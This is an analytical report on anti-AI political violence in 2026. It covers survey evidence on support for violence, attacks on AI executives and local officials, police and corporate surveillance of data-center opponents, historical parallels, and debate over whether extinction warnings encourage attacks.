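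These studies also measure support for violence, which is a poor guide to action. The reanalysis found little evidence that gender predicts support for political violence, although gender does predict who commits it. Other surveys find more support among men. Still, because one of the best-known predictors of violent behavior may barely predict support, researchers can't assume that whatever raises support also leads more people to commit violence.

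### Anger and feeling ignored

Fear may matter less than whether people think anyone in power listens to them. *Fueling the fire* (Turner, Reinhart and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of 1,713 American adults taken in the five weeks before and three weeks after the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how angry the election season made them, and said whether people like them had any say in government and whether officials cared about their opinions.

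Among people who felt ignored, more anger was associated with more support for violence and for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept election results. Among people who thought officials listened, moderate anger was associated with slightly more support, but extreme anger was not. Turner and colleagues suggest that these people act on their anger through lawful politics because they expect it to work.

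This is the best survey evidence for the idea that having no way to be heard helps turn a grievance into a justification for violence, but it is indirect because the anger was about an election rather than AI. Each person was also surveyed only once, so approval of violence may have come before the belief that officials never listen. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the questions about "partisan violence" also covered harassing opponents online. Monique Turner, who led the research, told Dolan that tolerance for violence was very low in the sample and that most angry people never become violent.

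### How many Americans support violence?

*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 8,248 adults, most of whom had answered the same questions a year earlier. The share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. Their willingness to commit violence themselves hardly changed.

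Support for political violence had fallen by mid-2026, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Support for political violence drops across the board* that willingness to hurt people also fell, among both liberals and conservatives. The attacks on Sam Altman's and Ron Gibson's homes happened that April, so a national surge in support for violence doesn't explain them. But a national survey would not detect a change among a few hundred people.

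The figure of a third of the country includes every respondent who accepted violence for at least one of 20 aims, such as stopping police violence or preserving a way of life based on European traditions. In 2024, the figure was 32.3% when researchers counted all 20 aims and 26.2% when they counted only 17.

Survey estimates of support for violence also depend on which answers count as agreement. PRRI's *Americans point to political leaders failing to condemn their followers' violent rhetoric* reports that two in ten Americans agreed that "true American patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country. When Wintemute and colleagues asked about almost the same statement, 5.9% agreed strongly or very strongly and another 18.1% agreed somewhat, so a journalist could accurately report either 6% or 24%.

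#### Vague questions and careless answers

Earlier surveys had found that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) is the main challenge to the high figures. Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with about 4,900 people and identified two problems.

Vague wording is one reason surveys can overstate support for political violence. McCaffree and Saide (2025), in *Support for Political Violence Among Americans*, asked people whether "violence is often necessary to create social change". Someone could agree while thinking of the American Revolution and still be horrified by a firebombing. Fewer people express support when asked about specific acts. In May 2026, about 7% of the 504 adults in Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) found it acceptable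 to assault somebody for a political cause they agreed with.

The other problem is that some people click through surveys without reading them. When few people really support violence, random answers in favor of it can easily outnumber sincere ones. Random answers can also create a link between fear and support for violence where none exists. Suppose 1,000 people answer two yes-or-no questions, one on whether they are very afraid of AI and one on whether they support violence. Of the 900 who read the questions, 10% are very afraid and 2% support violence, with no connection between the two. The other 100 answer at random.

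| | Very afraid of AI | Not very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Careful respondents | 90 | 810 |
| Careful respondents who support violence | about 2 | about 16 |
| Random respondents | 50 | 50 |
| Random respondents who say they support violence | 25 | 25 |
| Apparent support for violence | 27 of 140 (19%) | 41 of 860 (5%) |

Careless answers alone can make fearful people seem about four times as likely to support violence, and can raise the apparent level of support from 2% to nearly 7%. Westwood and colleagues found that inattention made the links between support for violence and its supposed predictors look about four times as strong as they were. After they corrected for both problems, their typical estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys. Any study of technological fear has to rule out careless answers before its result means much.

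#### The replies

Researchers who find higher support for violence have tried to deal with these problems. Wintemute and colleagues told respondents that "force or violence" meant physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury. They also didn't count answers of "sometimes justified", which people may pick to avoid thinking about an uncomfortable question. These steps make the answers less vague but do little about careless ones, because someone who clicks at random through 20 questions is almost certain to choose "usually" or "always" at least once.

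Another reply is that the low estimates are not reassuring. Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* found in 2024 that fewer than 4% of Americans supported crimes such as assault or arson against political opponents, and noted that 4% is still millions of people. Miller (2026) quotes an article by Pape and Price stressing that the competing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. That gap makes it risky to compare surveys that used different questions, even if each is useful for tracking change over time.

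Questions about ordinary political opponents may also miss anger at one particular person. In the survey in Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026), people were asked to name the one person they thought was causing the most harm to America. Many then supported aggression or even violence against that person. That question is closer to the AI narratives that blame a named executive than a question about Democrats or Republicans is.

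The Emerson College poll on the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson is a good test of these arguments. In that poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing acceptable, compared with 17% of all voters. The question was about a real killing, so these young voters can't have been thinking of self-defense or a revolution. In a September 2025 poll reported by The Washington Times (2025), 19% of people in the same age group said political violence was sometimes justified. So a specific question doesn't always produce a lower number, especially when people hate the industry the victim worked in.

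But "acceptable" is vague, even when the act is specific. Some respondents may have approved of murder, while others may have felt no sympathy for the victim or wanted to express their feelings about health insurance. Probably fewer than 200 of the about 1,000 voters polled were that young, so the margin of error for them was at least seven percentage points.

By contrast, Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence* reports that support for killing political opponents fell from about 3% before the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025 to 1% in the following weeks. The two cases suggest that people's reaction to a killing depends heavily on who the victim was, which makes it hard to predict how they would react to the murder of an AI executive.

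### Almost no fearful person attacks anyone

Fear of AI is common. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, about as many as feared a collapse of the electrical grid.

Suppose that 20 million adults are very afraid of AI, that ten of them will attack someone, and that a test correctly flags nine of the ten attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The numbers and the test are invented, and no existing method of predicting violence is nearly that accurate.

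| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 future attackers | 9 | 1 |
| 19,999,990 other fearful people | about 200,000 | about 19.8 million |

The police would have to investigate about 22,000 people for each attacker they found, and they would still miss one attacker. Even if the test wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, it would flag about 220 innocent people for every attacker it found. Real tests are much less accurate, and fear alone would be the least accurate, since it would flag all 20 million people.

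Fear could still be a cause of violence. If 12 of the other 240 million or so American adults attacked an AI target for some other reason, that would be one in 20 million, compared with one in two million among the very fearful. Very fearful people would then be ten times as likely to attack, even though all but one in every two million of them would never attack anyone.

The belief that the world is about to end is also far more common than violence based on it. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues that such beliefs make people more tolerant of risk and more willing to take extreme action. It cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone over it. The belief may contribute to violence in a few people, but something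 else must distinguish them from the rest.

### What else could explain the attacks?

Mental illness is one possible explanation for why some people who fear AI become violent, and the defense has raised it in the Altman case. Acute psychosis could make a common fear feel like an order to act. But most people with psychosis, like most people who fear AI, never attack anyone.

A personal crisis might also push someone toward violence. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Life events and change in support for political violence* compared people's answers in 2022 and 2023. Support fell for 19.9%, rose for 14.2% and stayed the same for the rest. Few life events were associated with a change. People whose finances had improved were more likely to become less supportive, while those who had given up on politics were more likely to become more supportive, which fits the finding about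 people who feel ignored. A survey like this may miss the crises that matter most, because people in severe crisis may well stop answering surveys.

Long-term conditions may matter as well as crises. Hruschka, in *Risk and Protective Factors Vary Across Countries*, found that people who lacked basic necessities were more likely to justify terrorism. People who felt they belonged, felt in control of their lives and thought well of science were less likely to. About a fifth of the variation was between countries, so American findings may not apply elsewhere.

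Imitation, unlike fear, can explain why attacks tend to resemble earlier ones. Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the US* (2026) describes social "scripts" that give aggrieved young people a violent template to follow. The Thompson killing may have been such a script for two of the men accused of attacks in April 2026. Young people may also be easier to influence in general. In the reanalysis of earlier research, young people's answers changed by far the most in both an American experiment meant to reduce support for violence and an Indian one meant to increase it.

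Attacks over AI may also be part of a broader rise in political violence. The Carnegie Endowment lists fear of AI among motives that aren't clearly left-wing or right-wing, and says that many attackers now combine beliefs from different ideologies. As more people become willing to attack someone, some of them will choose an AI company or a councilor who supports a data center, even if nobody has become more afraid of AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether attacks over AI increase faster than attacks over other issues, but there have been too few attacks over AI so far to tell.

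These explanations can all be true at once. A lonely, frightened and unwell young man might copy a famous killing and choose his victim because of what he believes about AI. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the attack, but that doesn't make any of them a good predictor of such attacks.

#### Is AI becoming a terrorist cause?

A few unconnected attackers don't amount to a lasting terrorist cause. McCabe, writing for CSIS, asks whether such a cause will emerge. That depends on more than how many people are afraid. The conditions Veilleux-Lepage describes in *Beyond Misuse* can last for decades without anyone organizing a campaign.

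People who attacked technology in the past came to violence by different routes. Kaczynski had a complete doctrine but bombed alone, the Earth Liberation Front could draw on a large environmental movement, and the people who burned 5G masts had no known organization.

Fear of AI is already widespread and lawful opposition is large, but the American suspects have no known connection to one another, and the European cells belong to an anarchist tradition that would continue without AI. It would be a stronger sign of a new violent cause if attackers cited earlier attacks over AI as their model, and if supporters raised money for them or wrote justifications that others then used.

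### What would show that a narrative caused an attack?

A narrative might turn a peaceful person violent. It might instead lead someone who was already violent to target an AI company, or give them an excuse afterwards. In each case, the attacker could leave behind the same document blaming AI.

Private records from before the attack could help distinguish these possibilities. If they showed that a man had read about extinction for a year, had never threatened anyone, and first wrote about killing after deciding that no government would act, that would be good evidence that the narrative helped make him violent. If he had spent the previous year threatening a former employer, the narrative probably changed only his choice of victim. If he first mentioned AI after his arrest, it may have been an excuse. Fleming used Kaczynski's journals in much the same way to separate his ideology from his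 personal resentments.

In the Altman case, the accused man's posts reportedly moved from an interest in AI safety to approval of martyrdom, as one would expect if the narrative contributed. The evidence would be weaker if his illness began first, or if he had earlier fixated on some other danger. A trial may not settle whether the narrative contributed, because a jury can convict someone of attempted murder without deciding whether he would have attacked anyone if he had never read about AI.

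One case can't show how much narratives matter in general. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who encountered a narrative with similar people who did not. They could follow the same group for several years and see whether fear of AI rises before support for violence does. They could also run experiments on how the wording of a warning affects approval of violence, though not on whether it produces an attack. Attacks are too rare to study with surveys. If one in two million fearful people became an attacker, a study that followed 10,000 of them would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including one.

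Threats against local officials are far more common, so they offer a better chance to test whether a narrative has an effect. Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused riots, and researchers could look for similar chance differences in how a story about data centers spread. For example, a conspiracy theory might reach one town months before another because an administrator of a local Facebook group happened to move there. If both towns had similar projects and hearings, researchers could compare the threats their councils received. One pair of towns would prove little, but if threats rose only after the story arrived in dozens of pairs, it would be hard to argue that the narrative was just an excuse for threats people would have made anyway.

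## How have authorities, platforms and companies responded?

In May 2026, WIRED reported that some analysts at fusion centers had begun to write about "anti-tech violent extremism". Fusion centers are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence, and most were set up after the September 11 attacks. The article, by Daniel Boguslaw, was based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers.

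### The documents

The documents summarized in Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* cover people ranging from Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, to residents who complained about data centers at town halls and budget meetings. Analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau were interested in LaSota's arrest and trial, while officials at several fusion centers were following the meetings. The New York analysts also predicted that AI might cause large protests in the next five years that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

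Analysts in Western Pennsylvania thought foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists might all target data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Analysts in Northern Virginia listed suspicious activities near such sites. The New American, a partisan magazine, quotes that list from WIRED in *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*. The list includes threats and attempted intrusion, but also photography and observation, which is how a resident would document dust or noise from a construction site.

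Police also buy intelligence from private firms. In January 2025 one such firm, SITE, sent out bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" server on the chat platform Discord, where a user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. SITE also flagged a video about the effects of a Meta data center on its neighbors in Georgia, though WIRED found no call for violence in it. SITE's founder, Rita Katz, defended the monitoring by saying that even trolling can reveal the mood of a community linked to real harm. That may justify monitoring the server, but it doesn't explain why police needed to know about the video.

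The quoted passages show what analysts read and worried about, but not how many people police investigated as a result or whether any warning prevented an attack. The FBI told Gizmodo only that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

### Has the FBI classified anti-AI violence as extremism?

Nothing in the public record indicates that the FBI has formally made anti-AI violence a category of extremism, although some readers took the documents to mean that it had. WIRED noted that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in no public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism.

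The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have official categories for domestic terrorism. Congress ordered the two agencies to agree on standard definitions and descriptions of it (FBI and DHS, 2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding and Conceptualizing Domestic Terrorism* lists racially motivated, anti-government, and animal-rights or environmental extremists among the categories. There is also a catch-all category, so the FBI could record an attack on an AI company without creating a new one.

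In 2026 the FBI director, Kash Patel, told senators that the greatest domestic extremist threats came from anarchists and "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and want it to collapse. The second category would include a militant accelerationist who attacked a data center, but not someone who attacked an AI company to prevent human extinction.

An agency can have an internal category for a threat before the public hears of it. In August 2017 the FBI reportedly circulated an assessment of a threat it called "black identity extremism". The public learned of it that October, when Foreign Policy obtained a copy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Categorization of Domestic Terrorism* (2017). The FBI dropped the term within two years, after heavy criticism.

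Analysts use labels to decide what to search for. The labels matter less in court, because federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a general crime that prosecutors can charge. *New “Terrorist” Threat* (Boguslaw and Klippenstein, November 2026) reports another label, "Eco-Nihilist/Anti-Human Extremism", and attributes it to a state-level analyst. The quoted definition covers people who combine extreme environmental beliefs with the view that humanity is harmful to the planet. It doesn't mention violence, so an analyst who applied it literally would include some harmless people.

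### The case for monitoring

Some of the threats are serious, and police can respond only to those they know about. On April 15, 2026, five days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby, told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed", and said he had come to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes it from company or police records. That month, a man who had applied for a job at the company under a false name allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children. A guard who knows about only one such event can't tell whether it is part of something larger.

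Local officials are more exposed, since few towns can pay for bodyguards. Amy Drake, a county councilor in Indiana, said somebody "swatted" her family in December 2025 while she was at a meeting about a data center. Swatting means making a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* also describes the January arrest of a Troy, Illinois, resident who allegedly threatened to shoot city officials or contractors over a proposed data center.

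In El Centro, California, sheriff's deputies arrested a 22-year-old who had allegedly threatened a developer in a Facebook group. He faces a felony charge. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* relayed news of the arrest. In this case and the one in Troy, the police had an alleged threat against identifiable people and didn't need to monitor everyone who disliked the project.

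Some attackers make no specific threat beforehand, which supporters of broader monitoring can cite in its favor. For example, no specific threat to Ron Gibson has been reported from before the shots at his home in Indianapolis. But general monitoring would have helped there only if it had singled out one person among all the angry residents, and hostility to AI is far too common for monitoring to do that.

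### The case against

In a December 2025 bulletin to other agencies, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside Philadelphia's police department, warned that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers. Its analysts acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to do so in the area. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed that it was genuine.

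Their examples included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to *Dune*'s Butlerian Jihad. They also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and assembly, so a noisy but lawful protest could count as a warning sign. There is little evidence on whether protesting predicts violence, but when Jamie Bartlett and colleagues compared terrorists with non-violent radicals, the non-violent radicals had more often joined protests.

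Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see. Pennsylvania has made this mistake before, and its governor, Ed Rendell, apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

#### Arrests at meetings and protests

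Police arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centers between January and early August 2026 (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Most had acted peacefully and broken only what the article's headline calls "petty rules". The best-known is Darren Blanchard, a farmer who spoke a few seconds past his three-minute limit at a council meeting in Claremore, Oklahoma, in February. Police took him to the county jail, and the city charged him with trespassing. 404 Media's *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall* reports that he will fight the charge.

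Thirty-seven arrests is a small number for a nationwide movement, and councils do need a way to end a speech, but they could switch off the microphone instead. A case in Dixon, Illinois, is harder to judge. Police arrested a man 12 hours after a protest he had organized outside the home of a former state legislator who now promotes a data center site. He faces felony charges of intimidation and stalking. A columnist in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, objects that police produced no credible evidence that he planned violence. But since the Indianapolis shooting, officials have good reason to fear a crowd at their door, whatever the crowd intends. In September, Scripps News was still reporting new arrests and new threats (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*).

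#### Critics as foreign agents

In June 2026, Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centers as a Chinese influence campaign. Republicans lead 55% of that opposition, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026).

President Trump went further in September, posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy that led back to China. Two days after his first post, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, believes the warning was aimed at critics of AI. The timing suggests that it was, but the department didn't name any protest. The law on foreign agents covers people who act at a foreign power's request or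 direction. A farmer who worries that a data center will affect his well doesn't become a foreign agent just because China would also like fewer data centers in the United States.

### Companies and platforms

Ellis and colleagues report that executives across the technology industry are reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products. Talking differently could do some good, because an executive who stops announcing that whole professions are doomed gives people less reason to feel desperate. But if the executive still believes it, the silence only leaves the public less informed.

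Large companies also employ threat-intelligence analysts to look for signs of an attack before it happens. In September 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that Anthropic was building a system to follow anti-AI activism. A "surveillance system" could be an alert for posts that reveal an executive's home address, or a file on every person who organizes a march. A company that has received death threats clearly needs such an alert, but keeping files on organizers would treat criticism as a danger, and would be especially hard to defend for a company whose own leaders warn about AI.

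Industry groups want to share more of what they learn with the government. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, describes months of lobbying to let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. The lobbyists also want the government to designate the industry as critical infrastructure, a status meant for systems, such as power and water, whose loss would harm the whole country. Power companies exchange warnings with the government on that basis, and data centers face some of the same risks. The danger is that a company could report its critics to the police and the police could give the company information that it has no right to collect. (Boguslaw also wrote the WIRED article and the story about "eco-nihilists", so much of what the public knows about this subject comes from one reporter who is very critical of it.)

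Some in the industry blame their opponents for the violence. After the shooting in Indianapolis, the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, said opponents of data centers were using "increasingly heated and false language" and that this had consequences. The police had not named a suspect at the time. Heatmap printed the statement, but its reporter objected to the word "false" because data centers can raise bills and damage the environment.

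Platforms have mostly acted against individual users and posts. Discord banned the man accused of attacking Altman's home. The ban came too late to prevent the attack, but it may stop admirers from gathering around the account. About three weeks after the 5G fires of 2020 began, Twitter went further and said it would remove unverified claims that could incite people to destroy phone equipment.

Banning a whole community has mixed results. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became much less active, but the members of one, a pro-Trump forum, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization after the move. A platform that closes an anti-AI forum might leave the angriest members talking only to each other, where neither moderators nor police can easily see them.

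### Guarding one target can endanger another

Physical security has a similar problem. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) studied terrorist attacks before and after several security measures. Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attackers turned to assassinating officials outside them. The measures still protected their intended targets.

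The equivalent for AI would be a shift from executives to councilors. Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center told Heatmap that threats increasingly name the officials who approve data centers. The Miami Herald reports that a West Point study also found grievances moving from executives to local officials, though the study is theoretical.

At least some of the threats have a simpler explanation. As companies propose more data centers, more councils have to vote on them, and more residents get angry with their council. Someone shot at Gibson's home four days before the attack on Altman's, so the security that companies added afterwards can't have diverted that gunman. The risk that attackers will switch to less protected targets is a reason to protect officials as well as executives, but there is little evidence so far that this has happened over AI.

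### What happened to the anti-nuclear movement?

Surveillance and arrests can also backfire by giving people evidence that lawful opposition is pointless. A resident who hears of Blanchard's arrest may conclude that the council never wanted to listen. Monique Turner and colleagues found that anger was associated with support for violence mainly among people who felt ignored, which makes this effect plausible. The effect is hard to test in the case of AI because the arrests are recent and there have been few attacks.

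The fight over nuclear power in the 1970s has a longer record. Residents then also opposed large buildings that national governments wanted. In 1990 the German sociologist Dieter Rucht compared the anti-nuclear movements of the United States, France and West Germany, and linked their different tactics partly to how each political system treated its opponents.

American opponents of nuclear power could intervene in licensing hearings and go to court. Some also broke the law peacefully. In 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The protesters had trained in nonviolence, and nobody died.

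France was much less open. The government had adopted a huge nuclear program in 1974 with little parliamentary debate, and local people had few ways to stop a plant. On July 31, 1977, tens of thousands marched toward the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, where the authorities had banned demonstrations. Most were peaceful, but some came ready to fight. Riot police used explosive grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher. About a hundred people were hurt, and several lost a hand or foot.

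Repression at Creys-Malville mainly frightened and divided the movement, and mass protest against nuclear power declined. France did have some sabotage afterwards, including a 1982 attack on the unfinished Superphénix reactor that injured nobody, but not the wave of attacks we would expect if repression reliably produced extremists. Opponents had lost a peaceful outlet as well as a violent one, and the government went on building.

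West Germany doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Its courts were more open to opponents of nuclear power than French courts were, and sometimes stopped construction, yet protesters and police fought pitched battles at Brokdorf and Grohnde in 1976 and 1977. The three countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of policing. The comparison does suggest that confrontation at protests is more likely when opponents have few official ways to object and policing is harsh, and that what happens afterwards depends on many other factors. It gives little support to the stronger claim that repression turns a protest movement into a terrorist one.

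### Do concessions reward violence?

Authorities can address a grievance instead of policing it. A town could require residents' consent before approving a data center, or make the developer pay for independent tests of nearby wells. It could name an official who must answer complaints by a fixed date, which would also narrow the accountability gap.

Such remedies are already available in many places. Fortune (2026) reports that one developer dropped a 250-megawatt data center after local officials changed the zoning rules following petitions, protests and public meetings. The research firm Data Center Watch counted as much opposition to data centers in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and found that it disrupted 75 projects. Opponents don't always win, and Gizmodo notes that Maine's proposed moratorium failed. But councils can show residents the list of disrupted projects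 as evidence against the mistaken claim that lawful opposition never works.

Remedies won't reach everyone who might turn violent. The moratorium in Marshall, Michigan, did not prevent a death threat against the mayor. No zoning rule would satisfy a militant accelerationist or a person who expects AI to kill everyone. Policing matters more for these people, as does treatment for those who are ill.

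The usual objection to concessions after an attack is that they teach people that violence works. This has some force, because people do imitate tactics that seem to have worked. In 1975, residents and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany. A court halted the work, and the plant was never built. Other activists, including those at Seabrook, copied the occupation.

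But the occupation they imitated was unarmed. The lesson people draw depends on who seems to have won the concession, and officials have some control over that. In Nottingham in 1811, a concession on rates also followed machine-breaking. The knitters resumed their attacks when employers ignored later agreements, which suggests that they cared about the rates and not only the thrill of winning.

Refusing every concession after a threat would let one anonymous letter-writer block a remedy that hundreds of neighbors had politely requested. It would also let a supporter of a data center defeat a moratorium by sending a threat while posing as an opponent.

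A council can avoid both problems by deciding as it would have without the threat. Salix, Iowa, came close to this when its council went ahead with the delayed vote and narrowly rejected a moratorium, so nobody could say the threats had worked. If residents had persuaded one more member, the council should have passed the moratorium and published its reasons, so that everyone could see whose arguments had persuaded it.

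## How can people warn about AI without encouraging violence?

Within days of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, people were arguing about whose words had led to it. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" (people who warn of extinction) to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Others replied that AI executives had been predicting disaster for years.

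### The dispute over blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes the fullest case against extinction warnings. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Weiss-Blatt as saying that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Compact's *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* calls it unsurprising that some people responded to warnings of catastrophe with force.

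This argument applies even to campaigners with good intentions. A campaigner who reaches a million people can't choose who is listening. If one of them is likely to hear "we are all about to die" as a call to violence, and there is a safer way to say the same thing, the campaigner should use it. The document in the Altman case, which allegedly referred to humanity's "impending extinction", gives the argument some support.

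But many true statements also risk contributing to violence. If a newspaper accurately reports that a factory has poisoned a river, a reader might become angry enough to attack the manager. The report would have contributed to the attack, but few people would blame the newspaper. Blame depends on whether the speaker had good reason to believe the warning and whether the wording made violence more likely than it had to be.

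PauseAI argues that silencing peaceful movements would leave frightened people isolated, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, says nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". If both groups closed, people would still hear about extinction from companies and researchers, so they might be just as afraid but have less to restrain them. Bartlett and colleagues found that non-violent radicals were more likely than terrorists to have protested. This fits the view that organizing offers an alternative to violence, though peaceful people may simply be more drawn to protest. PauseAI says the man accused of attacking Altman's home never joined one of its campaigns, though he had about two years to do so.

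Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, takes a position between these two. Covarrubias doesn't blame people who work on AI safety. But Covarrubias says others can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort". This is the most useful response because campaigners can act on it without first deciding who caused the attack.

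#### What executives say

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Tech Policy Press also mentions lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel warned of a Luddite Antichrist and a possible Armageddon.

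According to The National, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage is more worried about "AI evangelism", his term for executives making AI sound inevitable. Listeners can treat a campaigner's prediction that AI will take most jobs as a guess, but the same prediction from someone building the AI sounds like a decision already made without them. Executives, unlike their critics, can also change what their companies do.

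Mauro Lubrano agrees that ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment, and says people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of campaign groups.

Some critics think AI companies have a commercial reason to sound alarming. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, calls fear effective marketing and struggles to think of another consumer product whose makers so often warn that it might destroy civilization. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies avoid regulation by filling public debate with future dangers. But an executive can profit from a warning and still believe it, so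 profit is weak evidence of motive.

The argument about inevitability also doesn't fully fit the Altman case, because the alleged document was about extinction, not lost jobs. Nobody has shown whose warnings first persuaded the accused man. Campaigners and executives have made such similar claims about extinction that it is hard to blame one group for the attack and excuse the other.

OpenAI staff disagreed in public about how to respond to critics of AI. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, called some critiques of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said they had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on making OpenAI's models safe, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers and suggesting that they shouldn't express their concerns. Wolfe withdrew some of his criticism after reading Lehane's full interview,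 because Lehane had also said there were legitimate reasons to question AI.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns through petitions, lobbying and lawful protest. The accused man posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and warned him.

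In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI didn't identify in its statement which message led to the warning, but this one shows why moderation is hard, because someone about to call a senator could have written it. Banning everyone who writes like this would mostly remove peaceful people.

Clearer warning signs appeared elsewhere. Stop AI says he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone told him it would. He had also reportedly talked to podcast hosts about "Luigi'ing" technology executives. There is no report that anyone knew about all of this, but a moderator who did would have had good reason to worry.

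Stop AI was right to enforce its rule, but the conversation ended there. A moderator could have messaged him privately to ask why he wanted to know and whether he was all right. This might not have changed anything, but it would have taken only a few minutes. Groups could also agree to tell one another about serious threats, but they should keep that agreement narrow because nearly everyone who sounds desperate is harmless.

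PauseAI has rules that could support this kind of response. Its *Code of Conduct* bans threats and tells members to criticize ideas, not people. Penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* tells moderators to report concerns to a designated person, and lists distress, fear and sudden changes in behavior among the signs to look for. The protocol deals mainly with harassment and protecting minors. It would be more useful here if it also told moderators what to do when a member asks about violence or says that lawful action is hopeless.

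Both documents are undated, so they don't show which rules the moderators were following in 2025. Any rules would have covered only what he posted on PauseAI's own server. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when the group realized investigators might need them. Other groups could avoid that mistake by deciding in advance to keep such messages.

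Both founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. They started Stop AI in 2024 and protested nonviolently at OpenAI. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Police later jailed him for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

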